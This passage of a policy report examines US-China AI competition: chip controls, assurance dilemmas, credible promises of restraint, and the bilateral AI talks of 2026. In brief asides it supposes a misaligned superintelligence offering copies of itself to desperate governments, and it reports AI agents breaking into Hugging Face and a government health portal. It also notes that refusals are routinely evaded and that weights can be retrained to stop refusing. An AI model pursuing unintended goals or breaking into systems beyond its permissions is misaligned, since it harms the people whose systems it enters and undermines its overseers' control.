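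The damage would also reach other countries, so they have a strong interest in how bad defeat looks to the state that is behind. Katzke and Futerman think the danger of losing control of AI makes the race what they call a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to. The trust dilemma fits states that fear a disaster more than they want to win, but a state that regards defeat as ruin may still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

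So far, the evidence that trailing states are the reckless ones is weak. Rendall and colleagues find that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that people linked to the United States largely created the story of such a race. A government can also convince itself that it is cornered while its country is ahead. The Trump administration has cited the danger of losing ground as a reason to oppose regulation, although the United States leads in AI.

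Rendall and colleagues mention two other risks that a losing state might take. Both are speculative, and both involve relying on a machine that the state doesn't fully control. The state might automate its nuclear launch decisions to make sure it could still retaliate, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Or it might accept help from a misaligned ASI, one pursuing goals its makers didn't intend. Lukas Gloor has suggested that such an ASI could offer copies of itself to governments with little to lose.

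### Chips and the oil embargo

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Critics, who often cite the oil embargo that preceded Pearl Harbor, warn that the controls could corner China and push it to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, traces the policy to early worries about the misuse of AI in general, which later narrowed to a fear that China would reach AGI first and use it to gain unspecified advantages.

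Supporters reply that the controls keep China from gaining the military strength to challenge the United States. The essay *2028* argues for tighter controls and sets out two scenarios for that year. In the hopeful one, democracies stay ahead and set the rules, which gives them their best chance of engaging China successfully on safety. In the other, Chinese companies use American computing power to catch up with or overtake America.

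The two sides disagree about how a larger lead affects the state that is behind. A larger lead probably strengthens deterrence if it is useful but not decisive, because China would gain less from a war. But if China comes to see the lead as decisive, widening it increases the danger that China will take extreme risks. Controls would then also weaken China's best reason to be patient, which is its belief that it can still win.

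The comparison with 1941 is weaker than critics suggest.

| | Japan's oil, 1941 | China's AI chips, since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply cut | Most of the oil for the whole economy and navy | The most advanced chips and chipmaking tools |
| Substitutes | Few, apart from oil Japan could seize | Domestic chips, weaker imports, smuggling, rented computing abroad, more efficient software |
| Stockpile | About 18 to 24 months, used up as it burned | Chips that work for years but fall behind newer ones |
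| Time pressure | A foreseeable date when the fleet would stop | No such date, unless AI progress becomes explosive |
| Alternatives to war | Withdrawal from China and Indochina | Trade, bargaining, and developing its own industry |

The embargo reduced the amount of oil Japan had, whereas the controls mainly reduce China's share of the world's fast-growing AI computing power. *Opposing Data Centers*, an advocacy blog whose figures deserve caution, puts that share at 33 per cent before the controls and 14 per cent after them. If the world total grew tenfold in that time, China would be further behind but would have about four times as much computing power as before, and the hardware it already had would keep working.

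War would also solve less for China than it might have for Japan, which could hope to pump oil from captured wells. Taiwan's chip factories depend on Dutch machines, foreign materials and thousands of skilled engineers, and would probably stop working in an invasion. China could therefore deny the chips to America more easily than it could take them. This leads to the critics' best argument, which is that controls reduce what China would lose if those factories closed, since it would have more reason to keep the factories open if it bought most of its AI chips from Taiwan.

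In one respect, China has less of an exit than Japan had. The United States told Japan what it had to do to get its oil back, but has never published steps that would end the chip controls, so China can't escape them by complying. China still isn't cornered, because it can live with the controls while it looks for ways around them.

### How China has responded

China has looked for leverage, as the critics predicted, but mainly in trade. In 2023 it began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened the chip controls, it banned their sale to the United States. China also processes most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. In April 2025 it restricted exports of seven of them in response to American tariffs, and that October it announced much wider rules. Three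 weeks later Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, and the two governments suspended several of their newest restrictions for a year.

These measures hurt American companies and won concessions, and China could reverse them at any time. Japan had nothing comparable in 1941, when the United States depended on it for very little. China has a better option than a gamble because it can hurt the United States without fighting.

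China has also held large military exercises around Taiwan. The first of the recent series began in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan and two months before the chip controls. China has generally presented later ones as responses to Taiwanese politics or foreign support for the island. The timing gives little reason to think the exercises serve as a warning about chips, though they still could.

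China has put large sums into its own chip industry. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, and it now also sells AI chips. The AI company DeepSeek trained its widely noticed models of 2024 and 2025 on chips that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy American rules. Chinese chipmakers still trail the best foreign producers, and the controls on manufacturing tools make the gap harder to close.

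In 2025 Washington allowed Nvidia to resume selling China a less powerful chip, the H20, but Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. Beijing may have wanted to protect Huawei's market or feared hidden controls in the chips. Whatever its reason, the decision suggests that China needed the H20 less urgently than Japan's navy needed oil in the autumn of 1941. Washington has since loosened the rules further, and Rendall and colleagues cite its conditional approval of the more powerful H200 as a sign that the United States isn't consistently racing either.

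## What an acceptable exit could be

If the United States published the steps that would end its chip controls, China would have a way to comply, but an offer like this is an exit only if the target believes it will be honored. A government that gives up its best weapon usually has to do so before it knows whether the other side will keep its word.

### Why targets doubt the promise

Suppose a strong state orders a weak one to abandon a weapons programme and promises not to attack if it complies. If the weak state refuses, it loses 80 in an attack and nothing otherwise. If it complies, it loses 30 when the promise is kept and 100 when the strong state attacks anyway, because it has given up its means of defence. The weak state estimates a 60 per cent chance of attack if it refuses and an 80 per cent chance that the strong state will keep its promise if it complies. Its expected loss is 0.6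 × 80 = 48 from refusing and 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100 = 44 from complying, so it complies.

Now the strong state doubles its forces. The weak state becomes more certain that it will be attacked if it refuses (a 90 per cent chance), but it also thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that such a powerful neighbour will keep its promises, because the neighbour has little reason to. It expects to lose 72 by refusing and 79 by complying, so it now refuses, even though it finds the threat more believable.

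The political scientist Reid Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. In a 2021 article, Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro argued that a coercer's power strengthens its threats but weakens its assurances, and that a reputation for restraint makes the assurances easier to believe. They asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to respond to an imaginary coercive dispute with China, and the answers broadly supported the argument. But the respondents lived in a very strong country and probably had little experience of relying on a stronger state's promises.

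Pauly's evidence comes from attempts to make South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran give up nuclear programmes. Four cases are too few to show how often weak assurances cause coercion to fail, but they illustrate the problem. In 1991 the UN Security Council said it would lift its ban on Iraqi exports once Iraq had disarmed. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said the United States disagreed with governments that wanted to lift sanctions if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. A year later Congress made Saddam Hussein's removal an aim of American policy. Iraq had little left to hide by then, but proving this would have gained it little. Saddam also obstructed inspectors because he wanted Iran to think he might still have banned weapons.

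In December 2003 Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes after talks in which the Americans and British asked for the weapons but not for his removal. In 2011 NATO bombed his forces during a civil war, and rebels killed him that October. North Korea's government said at the time that the bargain had been a way of disarming Libya before attacking it. That is unfair to the negotiators of 2003, who hadn't foreseen the war, but a ruler weighing a similar offer has to allow for unforeseen events. He also has to allow for elections, which can bring in a leader who abandons the agreement. Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 from the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to it.

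### The Cuban missile settlement

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy sent warships to stop further deliveries and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could comply without endangering his country, so the Soviet state wasn't cornered. But complying would be a public defeat for him, and he could lose his position as a result.

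Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles under UN supervision. On the evening of 27 October his brother Robert, the attorney general, privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would also remove 15 Jupiter missiles from Turkey within four or five months. He insisted on secrecy and wanted an answer the next day. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October, and the United States had removed the Jupiters from Turkey by the following April.

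Khrushchev claimed that he had sent the missiles to protect Cuba, which CIA-backed exiles had invaded in 1961. The public pledge let him tell Soviet citizens and foreign communists that he had saved the island from another attack. The trade gave him a military concession of the same kind as his own, but he could tell almost nobody about it outside the Presidium, the party's ruling committee.

Kennedy's private promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey was fairly easy to believe because he gave up little by keeping it. The missiles were obsolete, and submarines with Polaris missiles could take over their task. If he had broken the promise, Khrushchev could have revealed the bargain and embarrassed him before his NATO allies and American voters. Robert Kennedy apparently saw this danger, since he handed back a Soviet letter that put the trade in writing. The promise not to invade Cuba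 was less firm because it depended on UN inspections, which Fidel Castro refused to allow. Even so, no American president invaded the island during the rest of the Cold War.

The trade may not have caused Khrushchev's retreat. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked from Soviet records, found that he had told the Presidium he would accept Kennedy's public terms before news of the secret offer reached the meeting. Fear of war may have been enough to make him retreat, with Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba giving him a way to justify it.

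Secrecy also helped Kennedy more than Khrushchev. Kennedy seemed to have won by firmness alone, and many Americans drew that lesson from the crisis for years. Khrushchev couldn't answer the charge that he had simply given in, so the exit worked less well for him than for the Soviet Union. China's leaders accused him of capitulation, and when his colleagues removed him in 1964, Cuba was among their complaints.

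### When an exit does harm

Khrushchev had complained about the Jupiters before the crisis, but he got them removed only by putting missiles in Cuba. A government that knew this could reasonably have concluded that starting a crisis wins concessions.

The chance of further demands can make conceding worse than risking war. Suppose a state loses 20 by conceding, while refusing carries an even chance of a war in which it loses 60, for an expected loss of 30. If no further demands follow, conceding is better. If each concession has an even chance of bringing another demand of the same size, the expected loss from conceding rises to 20 + 10 + 5 + …, or 40, and refusing is better. With these numbers, conceding makes sense only if the chance of a further demand is below one in three. The danger is greatest when the concession is public, leaves the challenger better off than before the crisis, and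 concerns a threat that the challenger can easily repeat. An exit that only restores the earlier position, like the one Bush offered Saddam in 1991, gives the challenger little reward.

Exits can also attract governments that only pretend to be desperate, as in the earlier model of a strong state dividing 100. That danger is greatest when the exit is something every government wants, such as money or territory.

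An exit that everyone expects in advance can weaken deterrence. Suppose a government is considering a land grab that gives it a 30 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 70 per cent chance of losing 60. The average result is 30 − 42 = −12, so it does not attack. If it expects its opponents to help it save face, halving its loss from failure, the average becomes 30 − 21 = 9 and it attacks. The same exit, offered after the attack has failed, might end the war sooner. A coercer therefore has some reason not to mention exits until a crisis begins, although a target has less reason to trust an offer it first hears during the fighting.

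None of this means that refusing to compromise is safer. In a 1988 study of 58 attempts to deter an attack on another country, Paul Huth found that deterrence worked better when the defender was ready to fight but also somewhat willing to compromise than when it simply conceded or refused to bargain. However, defenders may have compromised mainly with opponents who were ready to settle, so the policy may have helped less than these results suggest.

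### The promise not to trample

Kennedy could give up missiles he no longer needed, but a country with a decisive lead in AI would have to refrain from using the greatest advantage any state had ever held. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could make a promise to do so believable. Its rivals fear what they call "trampling", which means using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. Restraint is a policy of not trampling anyone even if powerful AI makes it easy. They recommend that the United States consider restraint for its own sake, because a preventive war with China or Russia would be extremely damaging even if America won.

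A promise made today has to hold after the balance of power has changed, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty that would hurt the United States now might matter little once its economy had grown many times over. The other main obstacle, which they call the type shift problem, is that intentions change, both because new people take office and because power changes the people who hold it. If each president were 95 per cent likely to honour the promise, the chance that five in a row would do so would be about 77 per cent. The real odds might be worse, since nobody has ever held such power and past conduct would be a poor guide.

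Governments often accept losses to prove their sincerity, but the type of loss matters. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 40 to any American administration, and dominating rivals later is worth a further 100 to an aggressive administration and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained administration would accept an immediate loss of up to 40 to look peaceful. The aggressive one would accept up to 140 because it would also gain the chance to dominate, so China learns nothing from seeing an administration take the loss. A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its word is more useful. A penalty above 100 would stop the aggressive administration without harming the restrained one.

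Loss of reputation is a penalty of this kind. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, which found that fear of this loss can make assurances credible. They doubt the penalty would be large enough here. American voters might forgive a president who broke a promise to a rival and left the country stronger, and a country that had outgrown the international system would have little need for foreign goodwill.

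The alternative is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action after which the United States could no longer trample anyone. For example, the United States could build only AI systems that lack the abilities needed to do so, or that refuse to use them no matter who asks. A guarantee that worked would hold even if a later president had different intentions.

### Three proposals and how they could fail

One of their proposals is to write respect for national sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want an AI system to behave. An officer who asked a system for a plan to disarm China would then get a refusal. But users often find ways around refusals, and anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. China would also have to be sure that no secret data centre held another model. Even a system that always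 followed its rules might help invent a sensor for ordinary research that someone else then used to find Chinese submarines.

Congress could also require the president to consult it before a first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent retaliation. Such a law would make it more politically damaging for a president to strike without consulting Congress. It would need careful wording, because an attack by AI-directed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. A war powers bill from 2014, which never passed, defined a significant conflict as one that involved members of the armed forces in combat for more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. Existing law also lets a president limit notice of some covert actions to eight members of Congress. The Trump administration held that it didn't need congressional approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in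 2025, so Chinese officials would have reason to expect a president to read any new law narrowly.

One proposal is modeled on house sales, in which a third party holds the buyer's deposit. The United States would keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. If the deposit were money, an aggressive government could wait until it got the money back and then attack. The chips could stay abroad indefinitely because the United States could keep using them.

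The number of chips needed is hard to estimate, and a deposit that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country with powerful AI. That country could also try to take the chips back by force, though it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf suggest that someone outside the bargain could also destroy the deposit. American policy is moving away from placing chips abroad. On 20 November Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

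Measures meant to reassure a rival can also alarm it. If the Pentagon suddenly tightened its rules for secret weapons derived from AI, China might conclude that such weapons were close. Patell and Guest accept this risk, and they accept that no single measure would reassure a rival that was certain America would gain a decisive advantage and misuse it.

Their better argument is that no rival is likely to be so certain. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 30 per cent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that America will get it first if so, and a 40 per cent chance that America would then trample them. The risk of being trampled is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6 per cent. If an American promise of restraint halves the last figure, the risk falls to 3 per cent. A government that would go to war over a 5 per cent risk would then stay at peace, even with considerable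 doubts about the promise. The promise also may not need to last for ever if China expects to catch up eventually.

### Making a rival's lead survivable

A state depends less on promises if it could survive their being broken. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* builds a programme around this idea, called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would show restraint in using new capabilities. It would also invest in better intelligence about foreign AI, keep up its own development so that it never fell decisively behind, and make its society much harder to damage. The programme centres on this last part, which includes dispersing and protecting data centres, securing infrastructure, and preserving the ability to retaliate for an attack.

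Mazarr offers this as an alternative to MAIM, the proposed system of deterrence by sabotage. He and two RAND colleagues had earlier argued that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also saw no clear point in AI development that would call for an attack, and doubted that intelligence agencies could identify one. Each government would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough, and whether they went to war would depend on its guesses. In this report's terms, the weaker state could still take its long shot under MAIM, but it would have no exit unless the threat of sabotage led to negotiations.

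Resilient Equilibrium would suit a slow transition. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, in some fields long before others, so no single moment gives one country mastery over the rest. If he is right, a state that falls behind usually has time to respond and is hardly cornered. If the change is sudden, his programme has a weakness, because a promise not to attack AI projects mainly protects the country in the lead. It asks the country behind to give up its means of stopping the leader. Hardening data centres also mainly protects the leader. If China expected American data centres to be beyond its reach in two years, and already feared what they would produce, it would have a reason to act before then.

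The title of Frelinger and Mueller's *AGI Rideout* (2026), which Patell and Guest list among earlier discussions of restraint and related ideas, recalls nuclear planning. A nuclear force can "ride out" an attack if enough of it survives to retaliate, so its government doesn't have to fire at the first alarm. A state that could similarly ride out a rival's AGI would have less need to attack preventively or rely on the rival's promises. To do so, China would above all need confidence in its nuclear deterrent. To reassure China, the United States might therefore have to accept Chinese missiles and submarines that it would normally try to counter. This has some precedent, since the United States at times during the Cold War designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for the best chance of winning.

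### Sharing the gains or stopping short

The leading country could also make second place less terrible by promising a share of the benefits, such as medicines, cheap computing or income. In the last section's example, a state that valued losing the race at 10 chose a reckless AI programme, and one that valued losing at 60 chose a careful one. The choice changes at a value of about 52. Suppose the promise, if kept, would raise the value of losing from 10 to 60. The trailing state would choose care only if it were at least about 85 per cent sure that the winner would keep the promise, because 10 + 0.85 × 50 = 52.5. Benefits delivered during the race would do more to encourage care than benefits promised for afterwards, because each delivery is evidence that the next will come.

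Income alone wouldn't help a government whose main fear is its own overthrow. The Chinese Communist Party might see a richer China under American protection as a defeat, whatever the average Chinese citizen thought of it.

Katzke and Futerman propose that states avoid the problem by not developing superintelligence. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed an agreement of this kind, led by the United States and China, which would cap the computing power used to train models and track AI chips. States would not have to trust a dominant power, because none would emerge. This approach comes closest to Fearon's own remedy for the commitment problem, in which the rising state limits the source of its new strength.

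The difficulty would then be verification. Each side would have to believe that the other had no hidden project, and the reward for cheating would be greatest when everyone else had stopped. A halt would be easier to verify than a promise of restraint because chips and large data centres can be counted, but better software could gradually reduce the number of chips a cheat would need. Both governments would also have to want the agreement. After the November summit Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, urged Congress to ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, while Trump said he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" it. A ban in the United States alone would relieve China's fear of falling behind but give Americans the same fear.

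### The American and Chinese talks

The two governments have started with something much smaller. In September 2026 they held a first dialogue on AI as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, at the end of a summit in Washington, they announced further talks and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", while Xi stressed the need to keep it under human control.

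The channel could help if a US company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid during a crisis and Beijing took it for an American attack. In July AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked what counts as an incident and who would be at each end of the line.

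A call also can't prove that an attack was accidental, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. The caller would be more persuasive if they shared the agent's records or helped to shut the agent down. Companies and intelligence agencies would be reluctant to release some of that information, so it would help if the two sides agreed in advance on what to share.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, had said the talks were meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. After the meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. VOA notes that no written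 statement from the summit included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance. Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, again without details. The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

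So far this is an unfinished telephone line. It could prevent an accidental war, which is reason enough to build it. But a Chinese government that feared American dominance would already understand the danger, and the calls wouldn't change what America could do with a decisive lead. Nothing announced by late November limited how either country might use superintelligence or offered the loser of the race a tolerable position. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Trump told journalists "Whoever wins SI wins", using his preferred name for AI. A Chinese official could quote that remark to argue that second place means defeat.

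The talks also left the chip controls alone. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a further restriction on China's access took effect the day the presidents met, and that Beijing's account of the meeting didn't mention chips. China threatened countermeasures that week.

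The trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, comes closer to an exit than the AI dialogue does. Each government gets something it wants, each can withdraw its part if the other cheats, and neither has to give up its leverage first. Washington could take a similar approach to chips by naming the steps that would earn China particular licences and granting those licences one at a time. Supporters of the controls would object that this gives away the lead they are trying to protect. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that a grand bargain on AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

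Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. Now is therefore a good time to set up the line, though it may be hard to get large concessions from either side.

The line might also fail in the crisis where it was needed most. The US and Chinese armed forces have met since 1998 to discuss avoiding accidents at sea and in the air. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that these meetings stopped in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and didn't resume until April 2024.
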